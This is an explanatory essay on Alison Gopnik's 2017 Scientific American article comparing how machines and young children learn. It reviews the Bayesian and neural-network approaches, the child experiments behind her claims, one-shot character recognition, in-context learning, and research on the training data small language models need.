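# Alison Gopnik's "Making AI More Human" (Scientific American, June 2017)

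## What does the article argue?

In *Making AI More Human* (Scientific American, June 2017), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik describes the two main ways computers were then learning about the world and compares them with how young children learn. She concludes that even the most powerful computers could not yet learn as well as a five-year-old, though artificial intelligence (AI) was beginning to draw on what psychologists know about human learning.

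Gopnik is a professor of psychology at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the biography for her 2024 talk *The Golem vs. Stone Soup*, she introduced the idea that probabilistic models could apply to children's learning. She writes as a participant, since her laboratory had been using one of the article's two methods for 15 years.

By mid-2017 computers could recognise speech and name the objects in a photograph, and they had beaten people at chess, Go and the quiz show Jeopardy. *Intelligent Machines That Learn Like Children*, published in Scientific American a year later, lists those victories. Each system did one job. The large language models behind today's chatbots came later.

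Gopnik opens with her grandson Augie, who at five knew about plants, clocks, dinosaurs and spaceships. He had worked out that a newly discovered titanosaur at the American Museum of Natural History ate plants and so wasn't that scary. Yet all that reaches him from the world is light on his retinas and moving air at his eardrums. People have asked since Plato's time how anyone can get from so little information to a conclusion like the one about the dinosaur's diet. Gopnik asks whether computers can do it too, and expects computer scientists to spend decades trying to build a machine that learns as effectively as a child's brain.

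### Learning from the data up

Gopnik uses "bottom-up" for learning that starts with raw data, such as the pixels of an image, and extracts patterns from them. She traces the idea to philosophers such as David Hume and to the psychologists Ivan Pavlov and B. F. Skinner. Its main modern form is the neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each layer builds a more abstract representation from the output of the layer below, going from pixels to a nose and then to a face. Deep learning trains a network with many layers by adjusting its connections until its outputs fit a large amount of data.

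Her first example is a spam filter. Spam often has a long list of recipients, a sender in Nigeria or Bulgaria, a million-dollar prize or a mention of Viagra, but a genuine message might have any one of these. Combinations of these features are better evidence, and some useful clues, such as patterns in the senders' IP addresses, are too subtle for a person to spot. So engineers give the network millions of e-mails, each labeled "spam" or "genuine", and training picks out the features that distinguish the two. The same method works for pictures labeled "cat" or "stegosaurus".

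The other prominent example is a program from Google's DeepMind that learned to play Atari 2600 video games. It began by making random moves, with no information about how the games worked. It used deep learning to identify features on the screen and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to favour moves that raised the score. The program beat expert human players at some games but failed completely at others that people find just as easy.

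Gopnik criticizes bottom-up learning partly because a computer often needs millions of examples to learn a category that a person can learn from a few. She also criticizes the kind of mistakes it produces. A trained network may miss an obvious cat, or label a random blur as a cat when no person would.

Gopnik gives one paragraph to unsupervised learning, which finds clusters of features in data without labels, and describes it as still in its relative infancy. That paragraph is more important now because language models learn by predicting the next word of text that nobody has labelled for the purpose, so they have more in common with this method than with the spam filter.

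### Learning from hypotheses down

In "top-down" learning, the learner instead starts with abstract hypotheses, works out what the data should look like if each were true, and revises the hypotheses when the data don't match. Gopnik traces this approach to Plato and René Descartes, and again uses an unwanted e-mail as her example.

The editor of a journal with a strange name wrote to Gopnik, mentioned one of her papers and invited her to contribute an article. The message had none of the usual marks of spam. But Gopnik knew that spammers exploit greed, and that academics can be as greedy for publications as other people are for prize money. She also knew that legitimate open-access journals had begun charging authors instead of subscribers, and that her work was unrelated to this journal's title. She hypothesized that someone had invented the journal to collect fees from academics. She had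 formed this hypothesis from a single example, and could test it further by looking up the editor.

Gopnik writes that she had in her head what a computer scientist would call a generative model, which is a model of the process that produces the data (not "generative AI"). Such a model can be run forward to predict what a scam would look like, including scams nobody has tried yet, or backward to explain why this e-mail is probably a scam.

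Generative models were central to AI in the 1950s and 1960s, but Gopnik identifies two problems with them. First, many hypotheses can fit the same evidence. The journal in her example might have been genuine. Second, it is unclear where the models' concepts come from, since few people would suppose that babies are born knowing how greed and deception lead to cons.

Bayesian models, her main case of top-down learning, add probability. Each hypothesis begins with a prior, which is its probability before the evidence comes in. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

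P(scam | e-mail) = P(e-mail | scam) × P(scam) ÷ [P(e-mail | scam) × P(scam) + P(e-mail | genuine) × P(genuine)]

Gopnik gives no figures, but invented ones show how the Bayesian reasoning works. Suppose that 30 per cent of invitations from unknown journals are scams, and that 60 per cent of the scams but only 5 per cent of the genuine invitations come from outside the recipient's field. The probability that an invitation from outside the field is a scam is then 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.035), or about 84 per cent. One message can raise the estimate from 30 to 84 per cent only because somebody has already supplied both hypotheses and a fair idea of how scammers behave.

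The article's case for Bayesian models is weakest here. Gopnik writes that they attempt to deal with both difficulties, but the calculation only determines how to weigh hypotheses the learner already has. It doesn't explain how a learner thinks of a con in the first place. She concedes much of this later, when she says that top-down systems need "a lot of work up front" to spell out the right hypotheses.

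### What children do that the machines did not

Gopnik argues that bottom-up and top-down learning have complementary strengths and weaknesses. Bottom-up learning can recognise cats without any prior understanding of them, but it needs a great deal of data. Top-down learning needs only a few examples and generalises more widely, as in a 2015 program that recognised unfamiliar handwritten characters, but people have to build in the hypotheses. Both approaches worked only on narrow, well-defined problems.

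Gopnik argues that children combine the strengths of Bayesian programs and neural networks. Augie learns from one or two examples, as a Bayesian program does, and extracts new concepts from the data, as a neural network does. He also invents ideas. He once explained that an adult who wanted to be a child again should try not eating healthy vegetables, because vegetables make children grow into adults. The conclusion is wrong, but it reverses something adults do tell children. Gopnik writes that "we have almost no idea" how this kind of reasoning emerges.

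Although this part of the article is headed "A Perfect Marriage", Gopnik describes no machine that combines the two approaches. She also describes no experiments with children. Her only support here for the claim that children combine the best of both is one sentence about what developmental psychologists have found and stories about Augie.

The article hardly discusses two subjects that are important in Gopnik's other work. The first is cause and effect. She mentions briefly that her laboratory and others had used Bayesian techniques to study how children learn causal relationships and when they change their beliefs. The second is active exploration, in which the learner chooses its own tests and learns from the results. She comes closest to it in her remark about looking up the editor and in her discussion of the Atari program, which learned from its own moves but which she treats only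 as a success for bottom-up methods. *Artificial Intelligence Helps in Learning How Children Learn*, the online companion piece from the same month, is almost entirely about causes, what children infer from experiments on a simple machine, and how few trials they need. Exploration became a main theme in her later essays.

Gopnik also doesn't propose a test for whether a computer learns as well as a five-year-old. This makes her main claim hard to check later, because "as well as" could refer to the number of examples needed, the range of subjects or the originality of the results.

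According to the article's subtitle, AI has revived because it began to draw on findings about children's learning, but in the body Gopnik attributes the return of neural networks to new deep-learning techniques, the steady growth of computing power known as Moore's law, and enormous data sets. None of these came from the study of children, and the inspiration she mentions for neural networks is the neuron. The subtitle fits the Bayesian work much better than the deep learning that Google and Facebook were then selling. Gopnik herself writes more cautiously that researchers were "beginning" to build in "some of" what we know about human learning.

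### The print and online versions

The article's current web version, *An AI That Knows the World Like Children Do*, differs from the original text. It still carries the June 2017 citation but mentions events that happened later.

The longest addition describes a DeepMind program that mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, without information about how humans play. This shows that bottom-up learning can work without a human-made data set, at least in a game whose rules determine the winner. A second addition, after the vegetable story, cites a 2017 paper in which Gopnik's laboratory found that children were better than adults at this kind of creative thinking.

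The third is a sentence about a 2018 call from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, for projects to simulate child development in computers. The call was probably for the programme that DARPA's *Machine Common Sense* describes. If so, Gopnik mentions only one of the programme's two strategies, which was to learn from experience like a child. The other was to learn by reading the Web, "like a research librarian".

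The article got its new title before the additions were made. Scientific American (2017) listed it under that title in the September issue of its psychology magazine, *Scientific American Mind*, and DiChristina called it the cover story in her editor's note to that issue, *From What to Whom?*. That reprint is too early to explain the additions, because DeepMind did not unveil the self-taught Go program until October 2017.

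A later reprint better explains the additions. Scientific American reprinted the article in a 2019 special edition about genius and creativity, and another piece from that edition, *Nurturing the Young Genius*, contains an update that mentions 2019. The online reading list also gives the book *Possible Minds* as "in press", but by March 2019 Gopnik was writing about it as a new book in *What AI Is Still Far From Figuring Out*. The additions therefore most likely date from 2018 or the first weeks of 2019. This is an inference from dates, as the web page has no note about a revision.

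In October 2017, *Scientific American* published two letters about the article in *Readers Respond to the June 2017 Issue*. James Loewen found top-down learning easy to understand because it resembles school, but he asked whether a bottom-up machine makes guesses and tests them, and with what logical tools. Barry Maletzky asked why anyone would spend so much money imitating the brain when people make hundreds of thousands of new ones every day ("they are called babies"). The magazine printed no reply from Gopnik.

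### No "technological golem"

Early in the article, Gopnik suggests that AI provokes strong feelings because people have a "deep-seated fear of the almost human". Her examples include the golem (an artificial creature of medieval legend), Frankenstein's monster and the robot in the film *Ex Machina*. In the last paragraph, she replies to people who claim that AI threatens human existence. She asks readers who hear such warnings to remember how mysterious the human mind still is, and says we shouldn't think that a new "technological golem" is about to be unleashed.

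Gopnik acknowledges that AI could do harm. She mentions military research on AI control of weapons and says that people will need to be much smarter than before to regulate the new technologies. She adds that natural stupidity can do far more damage than artificial stupidity. She also concedes that advances from more data and computing power alone, without any new understanding of the mind, could still have "momentous, practical consequences".

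The obvious objection is that a system need not learn like a child to be dangerous. If a machine can plan an attack or run a weapon, it matters little how many pictures of cats it needed in training. The article concedes that data and computing power could have very large effects without any childlike learning, which makes the objection harder to resist. The history of the golem shows that the fear is old, but an old fear can still be correct about a particular machine.

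Part of the argument still holds. The golem in the story copes with the whole world well enough to escape its makers, and systems that each managed one narrow task were unlikely to do the same. Read this way, the passage is a judgement about 2017 and the years just after it. Gopnik's March 2019 column supports this reading, because in it she thought neither immortality nor the end of the world terribly likely, "at least in the near future".

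### Gopnik's later view of large models

Gopnik still rejects the idea of AI as a golem, but for different reasons. In 2017 she treated computers as learners that lagged behind children. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models, the networks that companies train on vast collections of text and images, belong with writing, print and Internet search as ways for people to get at what other people know. They don't think these models should be seen primarily as intelligent agents, which act on a changing world, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and form new goals. They also compare large models to markets, where a price condenses a mass of detail into a useful but incomplete summary. Shalizi (2025), one of the co-authors, calls the position "Gopnikism" and defines a cultural technology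 as one that changes how culture passes from mind to mind.

In her talks Gopnik contrasts the golem with another folk tale, which the John Templeton Foundation retells in its report of an evening in Los Angeles. Travellers claim that they can make soup from stones alone, but the soup turns out rich because villagers add carrots, onions and chicken. The stones represent the learning algorithms, and the food represents the writing and pictures of millions of people, along with the work of those who label data and rate answers. Gopnik's essay *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026), in Microsoft AI's magazine The Humanist Review, retells both stories and adds a third about a digital child. She still considers the technology important. She told the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025) that a kitten is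 a genuinely intelligent agent but changes very little, while print changed the world.

Cowen objected that newer "reasoning" models prove theorems and solve new problems. Gopnik answered that they reproduce patterns of reasoning found in human text, and compared them to the Berkeley library, which holds more information than any person but is not a thinker. The comparison is weakest on Cowen's point, because nobody can find a proof in a library if none of its books contain it. Farrell and colleagues also claim that "scaling", adding more data and computing power to current designs, will not turn large models into agents, though they see no reason in principle why some other artificial system could not become one. At the Los Angeles evening, several listeners worried that Gopnik was underestimating the risks. She replied that the golem story distracts from the real worries, and called for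 regulation. When asked what would change her mind about current systems, she described one that could, like a two-year-old, explore the outside world by itself and change what it thought because of what it found.

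## What evidence did the article rest on?

The papers behind Gopnik's article contain good evidence that preschoolers can infer causes from a few well-chosen observations, but much less evidence of how they do it.

### Bayes' rule, one clue at a time

The earlier formula for the scam e-mail is a case of Bayes' rule with two hypotheses. For any number of them, with h as one hypothesis and D as the data, it becomes:

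P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) ÷ Σ P(D | h′) × P(h′)

The sum runs over every hypothesis h′ the learner is considering. With only two hypotheses, as in the fake-journal example, odds are easier to work with. The odds of a scam after seeing the evidence are the odds before seeing it, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the e-mail is a scam than if it is genuine.

Take an academic who is more trusting than the one imagined earlier and supposes that only 20 per cent of such invitations are scams (all the numbers here are invented). The prior odds are 1 to 4. Suppose the e-mail's features have a probability of 0.6 if it is a scam and 0.05 if it isn't. They are 12 times likelier under a scam, so the odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. The academic then looks up the editor and finds nothing, which has a probability of 0.5 for a scam and 0.05 for a real journal. That multiplies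 the odds by ten, to 30 to 1, or about 0.97. The warier academic who began at 30 per cent would now be at about 0.98, so their different starting points hardly matter any more. (The calculation assumes that, once we know which kind of journal it is, neither clue makes the other more likely.)

In the article's online companion piece, Gopnik values beliefs that are both stable and flexible. A well-confirmed belief survives one odd result, but enough contrary evidence will overturn it.

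### Gears, tummy aches and blickets

The companion piece describes a machine with a switch and two spinning disks, used to test whether children can form a causal model, a representation of what causes what that predicts the effects of acting on a system. *Preschool children learn about causal structure from conditional interventions* (Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour, 2007) used a toy whose switch made two gears turn together. One gear might drive the other (a causal chain), the switch might drive each separately (a common cause), or each gear might need the other. Watching the gears turn can't show which is true, but an intervention (changing one thing to see what else changes) can. If the yellow gear turns without the green one, but the green gear doesn't turn without the yellow, then yellow drives green.

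Seventy children aged three and a half to five and a half took part. In the main conditions an experimenter removed each gear in turn, flipped the switch, and asked the child to choose among three pictures of how the toy worked. Between 65 and 86 per cent chose correctly, depending on the structure, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. A control group of 16 saw the same gear movements with the switch hidden, so a gear might have been still only because the switch was off. As expected, these children did no better than chance.

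Children did less well when they experimented on their own. Schulz and colleagues let 40 other children play freely with the toy. Of the 18 who happened to produce all the evidence needed to identify a chain, only 7 picked the right chain, while 10 picked the common cause. *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure*, a 2016 study of five- to eight-year-olds, found that those who chose their own interventions could not correctly identify a chain until they were six or seven. The preschool result is therefore mostly evidence that children can learn from an adult's well-designed demonstration.

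It is also weak evidence for Bayesian inference in particular. The toy always worked the same way, so each picture either predicted what happened or was wrong. A child could solve the problem by ruling out the wrong pictures, without using probabilities.

Prior beliefs matter more in the work on psychosomatic causes, which Gopnik credits to Elizabeth Bonawitz and Laura Schulz. In *Can Being Scared Cause Tummy Aches?* (2007), Schulz, Bonawitz and Griffiths tested 80 children aged three to five. In one story, Bunny feels scared about show-and-tell every morning for a week, eats a different food each time, and always gets a tummy ache. In the other, Bambi runs through the cattails and one other place every morning, with the other place changing each time, and always gets itchy spots. Both stories have the same statistical pattern, but preschoolers generally don't believe that feelings can cause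 illness.

All the four- and five-year-olds who heard the full Bambi story blamed the cattails. Only half of those who heard the full Bunny story blamed fear, but that was well above the 12 per cent among children who heard only the last day. At three and a half, 94 per cent blamed the cattails and 12 per cent blamed fear. The youngest children learned from neither story. Among the older children, the same evidence strengthened belief in a plausible cause much more than in an implausible one, as Bayes' rule requires. A simple count of associations cannot explain this difference.

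Half is also the result we would expect if children guessed between two answers. Schulz and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with three possible causes, then asked why a worried puppy's stomach hurt, and found that four- and five-year-olds applied the new idea to the puppy. But in a separate test, the Bunny story did not make children more willing to accept that worrying can cause headaches. This study can't establish Gopnik's claim that a Bayesian model can predict "just when and how" a child's view will change, because it compared age groups after a single story and did not follow any child over time.

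The third line of work uses the blicket detector, a machine that lights up when certain objects ("blickets") are put on it. The machine can follow an OR rule, where any one blicket starts it, or an AND rule, where it takes a combination. In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (2014), Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues tested whether people could learn the rule and apply it to new objects. Their second experiment included 74 children, most of them four or five years old, and 82 Berkeley undergraduates. Some first saw objects that started the machine singly, some saw objects that started it only in a pair, and some had no training.

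Everyone then saw the same ambiguous events with three new objects. Object D failed three times alone and E failed once, but D and F together lit the machine. Under the OR rule F alone set it off, but under the AND rule D is a blicket too. After AND training, 92 per cent of the children called D a blicket, compared with 25 per cent of the adults. Asked to start the machine, 21 of 25 children used several objects, while 18 of 28 adults used just one. After OR training no child used more than one, so the children weren't using several objects regardless of what they had seen.

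Lucas and colleagues added a trial with all three objects together, so that D and E each had as many successes as failures. A learner who only counted associations would treat the two alike, but the children favoured D. This result rules out a very simple kind of bottom-up learning, though not a deep network, which can learn much more than pairwise associations.

Whether the children were "better" depends on the situation. The AND rule is unusual, and adults' preference for OR presumably serves them well with most machines. The adults also had to learn from events somebody else had chosen, and a 2026 study found that adults do much better on the AND rule when they choose their own tests. Still, the age difference extends beyond one group of preschoolers. Gopnik and eight colleagues extended the comparison through adolescence in a 2017 paper in PNAS. *When children are better learners than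 adults are*, a talk abstract from that September (Gopnik, 2017), reports the same advantage for younger learners in Peru and in Head Start programmes in Oakland, California.

### The program that learned to write

The article's example of a machine that learns from very little is the 2015 character program. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum introduced it in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Science), along with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems.

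The program contains a generative model of handwriting. To generate a new character, it first chooses a number of strokes, each running from when the pen is put down to when it is lifted. It assembles each stroke from a library of small pen movements, each of which depends on the one before. It then places the stroke at the start or end of an earlier stroke, somewhere along it, or independently. To write an example of the character, the program adds some wobble to the movements, may stretch or tilt the whole character, and turns the path into ink.

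To recognize a character, the program runs the model backward, searching for pen movements that could have produced a single image. There are too many to try them all, so a fast bottom-up routine proposes candidates and the program refines the most promising ones. It then fits the best few to a second image and calculates how probable that image would be if it showed the same character. So the article's main example of top-down learning already relied on some bottom-up processing.

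In the test, the learner sees one image of a new character and has to find another example of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Someone guessing would be wrong 95 per cent of the time. People were wrong 4.5 per cent of the time and the program 3.3 per cent, though the people answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate. A standard convolutional network, the usual kind for images, was wrong 13.5 per cent of the time, and a Siamese network, which is designed to compare pairs of images, 8.0 per cent. The program also drew new examples of characters, and judges who had to tell these from people's drawings were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

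The program saw only one example of each new character, but it had already learned from 964 characters in 30 other alphabets, using recordings of the pen movements as well as the finished images. Lake and colleagues had also built in the idea that characters are drawn with a pen, stroke by stroke. When they disrupted part of what the program had learned from the other alphabets, its error rate rose to 11.0 per cent. When they allowed it only one stroke per character, its error rate rose to 14.0 per cent, slightly worse than the standard network's.

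The strongest result in the program's favour came from cutting this preparation to five alphabets. The program's built-in knowledge of how people write made up for much of the lost data, so its error rate barely changed, while the standard network's rose to more than 20 per cent.

A neural network had beaten the program's score before Gopnik's article came out. *Attentive Recurrent Comparators* (March 2017) introduced a network that compares two images by looking back and forth between them. Its error rate was 1.5 per cent on characters from the same alphabet. But its training set had four times as many characters, because the researchers counted each rotated character as a new one, and they also distorted the images at random. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, in *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), objected that people manage with far fewer alphabets. They also retrained a leading method,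 the prototypical network, on the original test.

| Learner | Errors after 30 alphabets | Errors after 5 alphabets (two sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian program, 2015 | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| Standard convolutional network, 2015 | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |
| Prototypical network, retrained for the 2019 report | 13.7% | 30.8% and 29.3% |
| Prototypical network with rotated characters added | 6.0% | not given |
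| Attentive recurrent comparator, 2017, with rotations and distortions | 1.5% | not given |

Later networks closed the gap with less help. *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (2020) combined neural networks with an explicit model of strokes and reached an error rate of 5.7 per cent, with much less designed by hand than in the Bayesian program. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) described a network that exceeded human accuracy on the original test without training on rotated or distorted characters. The network had a built-in way of matching the parts of two images and the relations between them, so this is a success for neural networks but not for learning without built-in structure.

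More recent scores look even better but are hard to compare with earlier ones. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (November 2026) cites 98.7 per cent accuracy (a 1.3 per cent error rate) for a 2022 method choosing among 20 characters from one example each. These scores appear to come from the format most researchers now use, which mixes characters from different alphabets, making them easier to tell apart. The prototypical network's error rate was 4.0 per cent in that format and 13.7 per cent on the original test.

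At the other extreme, *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) describes a method with no background training. Its designers call its classification good but "not excellent". Together, these results no longer support the idea that recognising a character from one example requires a Bayesian program, but they do show that researchers have to supply either more background data or more structure. Large pretrained models use far more background data.

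### Do children learn this way?

Gopnik's companion piece moves quickly from the claim that Bayesian models predict children's answers to the claim that children learn much as scientists do. *Preschoolers can outsmart college students at figuring out gizmos* (Medical Xpress, 2014), a Berkeley press release about the blicket study, goes further, stating that preschoolers "instinctively follow Bayesian logic".

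The study itself supports less than that. Lucas and colleagues modelled the chance that n blickets start the machine as

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−g(n − b)))

where b sets roughly how many blickets it takes and g sets how reliable the machine is. They then looked for the priors over b and g that best matched each group's answers. The best match for adults was a firm belief that one blicket is enough (b averaging 0.2, with a variance of 0.05). For children it was a much looser belief (an average of 1.2 and a variance of 1.9). The model's output correlated with people's judgements at 0.93, which is impressive, but the researchers had tuned the priors to those same judgements. It is a good description of the answers rather than a forecast of them.

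The same answers also fit another explanation, that children have the same priors as adults but search more adventurously, accepting unlikely hypotheses that an adult would reject. Lucas and colleagues write that the two accounts make almost identical predictions here, and that their results can't show whether children have more open-minded beliefs or search more adventurously. *When Younger Learners Can Be Better* (2015), which Gopnik wrote with Lucas and Thomas Griffiths, still presents both as possible factors.

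Most defenders of these models claim only that Bayes' rule describes the problem the child is solving and what a good solution looks like. They leave the mechanism open, so they don't have to show that a four-year-old multiplies probabilities. I think that defence works, but it makes the models less useful for Gopnik's purpose, because an engineer who wants to build a machine that learns like a child needs the mechanism.

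Two harder problems remain. One is where the hypotheses come from, which Gopnik admits is unclear. In the experiments, adults largely supplied them. Researchers gave children pictures of the possible answers in the gear study, ended the Bunny story with a choice between fear and a sandwich, and told children in the blicket study that blickets have "blicketness" inside, partly to suggest that two might be needed. Lucas and colleagues show that children can learn which kind of rule applies, and so which specific hypotheses to take seriously. But the researchers chose the family of rules that their model could consider, so the study doesn't explain where those rules come from.

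The other problem is that the sum in Bayes' rule covers every hypothesis, and the number of possible causal models grows very quickly with the number of variables. Three variables allow 25 causal diagrams without loops, five allow 29,281, and ten allow more than four billion billion. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), Yiu, Allen and colleagues, including Gopnik, call this kind of inference "intractable" because the space of hypotheses is too large. They still think the Bayesian framework captures children's causal learning remarkably well.

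One reply is that children sample a few hypotheses instead of doing the whole sum. In the best-known method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, the learner holds one hypothesis at a time, considers a small change to it, and tends to accept the change if the result is plausible and fits the data. Over a long run, the share of time spent on each hypothesis matches its posterior probability. Gopnik reviewed the idea with Bonawitz and two others in a 2014 paper, "Sampling in cognitive development". Sampling would also help explain why children's answers vary so much. A child who samples and thinks a scam is 75 per cent likely will say "scam" about three times in four instead of every time.

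Sampling reduces the computation needed for the search, though the search can still be very slow in a large space. It doesn't solve the problem of new concepts, since a learner with no concept of deceit won't come up with the idea of a fake journal by making small changes to other hypotheses about e-mail.

Another reply is that children are born with "core knowledge", such as expectations about objects and people, which rules out most hypotheses. Yiu and colleagues accept that this might help with the search but think it restricts learning too much, because causal learning is valuable for letting people go beyond what they were born with. It lets them work out how to use a TV remote, or eventually replace their intuitive physics with scientific physics. Yiu and colleagues propose instead that learners seek "empowerment", meaning varied actions with predictable effects, and so find causes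 by looking for what they can control.

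## Do machines still need far more data than children?

Gopnik claims both that training a neural network takes an enormous amount of data and that a trained network can't pick up something new from a few examples. She had little reason to separate these claims in 2017, when each network did one job and teaching it a new category meant collecting thousands or millions more labelled pictures. The first claim still holds for large language models, which need more training data than anything she described. The second holds less well, because these models can often do a new task after seeing it done once or twice.

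### Learning from a few examples

Brown, Mann and colleagues began *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) with nearly the same complaint as Gopnik's, that language systems needed thousands of labelled examples for each new task, while a person needs a short instruction or a couple of demonstrations. Their answer was GPT-3, a network that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. To give it a new task, a user typed some worked examples into the prompt, followed by an unfinished one, and the model continued the pattern. This process, called in-context learning, changed none of the network's connections.

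The ability comes from the training text, which contains many small repeated tasks, such as a list of words with their translations. A network that works out the pattern partway through the list predicts the rest of it better, so training favours networks that adapt to the text they are given. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3 per cent right with no examples, 68.0 per cent with one and 71.2 per cent with several. It could also use an unfamiliar word in a sentence after reading one definition. Larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones.

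Gopnik credited top-down methods, such as the 2015 character program, with the ability to learn from a few examples. But GPT-3 gained this ability through bottom-up training on unlabelled data, which she had described as being in its infancy.

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from scratch or recognises one it met in training. The trivia result looks like recognition, since a few sample questions can show what kind of answer the user wants but can't teach the answers to other questions. The unfamiliar word is harder to explain that way. Even recognition could still count as learning, because a Bayesian learner also chooses among hypotheses it already has, and Gopnik called that learning.

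Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, tested word learning more carefully. They replaced words such as "ski" with meaningless stand-ins. Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta, saw four stand-ins, each in four sentences, and had to match a new sentence to the right stand-in. It was right 71 per cent of the time on speech to children and 78 per cent on a more mixed collection of text, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

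Wang and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on the same two collections, which held about 6 million and 8 million words, roughly what a child hears in a year. These networks scored 72 and 77 per cent on words that had not appeared in their training, almost the same as Llama. They did this well because the researchers had trained them on the same exercise with thousands of other disguised words. So a network can learn a word from a few sentences without training on the whole internet, if its training is designed around that skill. GPT-3 acquired a much wider range of skills without such a design, but it needed far more text.

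### Why a child needs fewer words

The claim about training data has held up much better. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) reports that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, which makes 30 to 40 million a rough upper bound by the age of three. Developers routinely train even openly available language models on trillions. At 40 million words every three years, a child would need 75,000 years to hear one trillion.

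Frank's explanation is that children get better at learning words as they go. The study treats each word as a bucket that fills with drops of experience until the child can say the word. The chance that a child says a particular word is

P = e^(θ − δ) ÷ (1 + e^(θ − δ))

where δ is the word's difficulty and θ is the child's ability, which rises with κ times the logarithm of age. In other words, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to the power κ. If κ is 1, every drop is the same size. If κ is above 1, later drops are bigger.

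Frank fitted this model to records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. On at least three occasions, each child's parents had ticked off the words the child said. Three of the five data sets were in American English, one was in Norwegian and one in Japanese. The estimates of κ ran from 10.6 to 13.3, far above 1. If a 20-month-old has a 10 per cent chance of saying a word, the chance two months later is about 11 per cent with κ at 1, but between 23 and 28 per cent with Frank's values. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

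For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models, which use an older and smaller design than GPT-3, on 24 million words of speech to children. Frank measured how quickly each word became predictable, on a scale equivalent to κ, and the values clustered around 1, which indicates no acceleration. Because these models went through the same text several times, Frank also trained separate models on increasing amounts of it, starting at half a million words. They showed no acceleration either.

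This fits the usual "scaling law" for language models, in which the prediction error L depends on the amount of data D:

L = E + B ÷ D^β

E is the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and B and β are constants. Each doubling of the data multiplies the removable error, L − E, by 2^(−β), so it removes the same share however much data the model has already had. For children, each doubling removes a larger share than the last.

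Frank acknowledges that parents' reports partly measure how well a child can talk, not just which words the child knows. He also acknowledges that the evidence is a statistical fit, with no experiment that changes one factor to see whether the acceleration stops. Frank suggests that children speed up partly because their memory and processing mature, and partly because they use the language they know to work out the rest. The exponent doesn't show how much each cause contributes. If maturation accounts for most of the acceleration, the exponent is of little use to an engineer designing a learning method.

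The models were also small, and their training stopped at 24 million words. In-context learning, the closest thing in a language model to a preschooler picking up "ibex", usually appears only with much more data. The study therefore shows that networks' learning doesn't speed up when they train on about as many words as a child hears, but it doesn't rule out a similar speedup much later in training.

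### Training on a child's share of data

In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that reached its fourth edition in 2026, researchers train language models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. A standard test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and measures how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed the results in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. The best model chose correctly 81 per cent of the time after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million, compared with roughly 90 per cent for an individual adult. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words.

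That gap is small in one respect. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some entries did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion adjustable connections. But scores are lower on constructions that linguists think are hard to learn from what children hear. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on a test of those constructions, where guessing gives 50. Such models hardly beat chance at forming questions, and increasing the training data from 10 million to 50 million words did not help.

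The small models can still learn abstract patterns. In *BabyLM's First Constructions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) tested eight entries from the 2024 competition on phrases like "day after day", in which the two nouns must match. For phrases absent from its training text, the best model gave the right noun an average probability of 81 per cent. It also learned to distinguish "so happy that I cried", where the happiness causes the crying, from "so certain that I saw you", where the certainty doesn't cause the seeing. But it was barely better than chance at telling when people meant an idiom figuratively, probably because idioms are rare and a learner has to encounter each one to learn it.

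However, these models don't learn under the same conditions as children. The competition now allows up to ten passes through the text, and speech to children made up only about a tenth of the training data for the winner of the second edition. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more of that speech. Models trained on 4.3 million words of it scored the same on the standard grammar test as models trained on Wikipedia. Putting simple material first hasn't reliably helped either. If these networks learned as children do, input more like a child's ought to make some difference.

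Some of the progress also depends on large models. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, describe an entry that led the multilingual competition when they submitted it. They used a large language model to summarise and translate the training text. Their small network stayed within the word limit but benefited from a model trained on vastly more data.

In-context learning shows the shortage most clearly. Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing the entries on some tasks through prompts alone, with no extra training for each task, but dropped the idea because models trained on so little text don't develop reliable in-context learning. They cite earlier work that found the necessary mechanisms developing only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), perhaps a hundred times what a three-year-old has heard. The rehearsed networks of Wang and colleagues avoided this problem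 for one kind of task.

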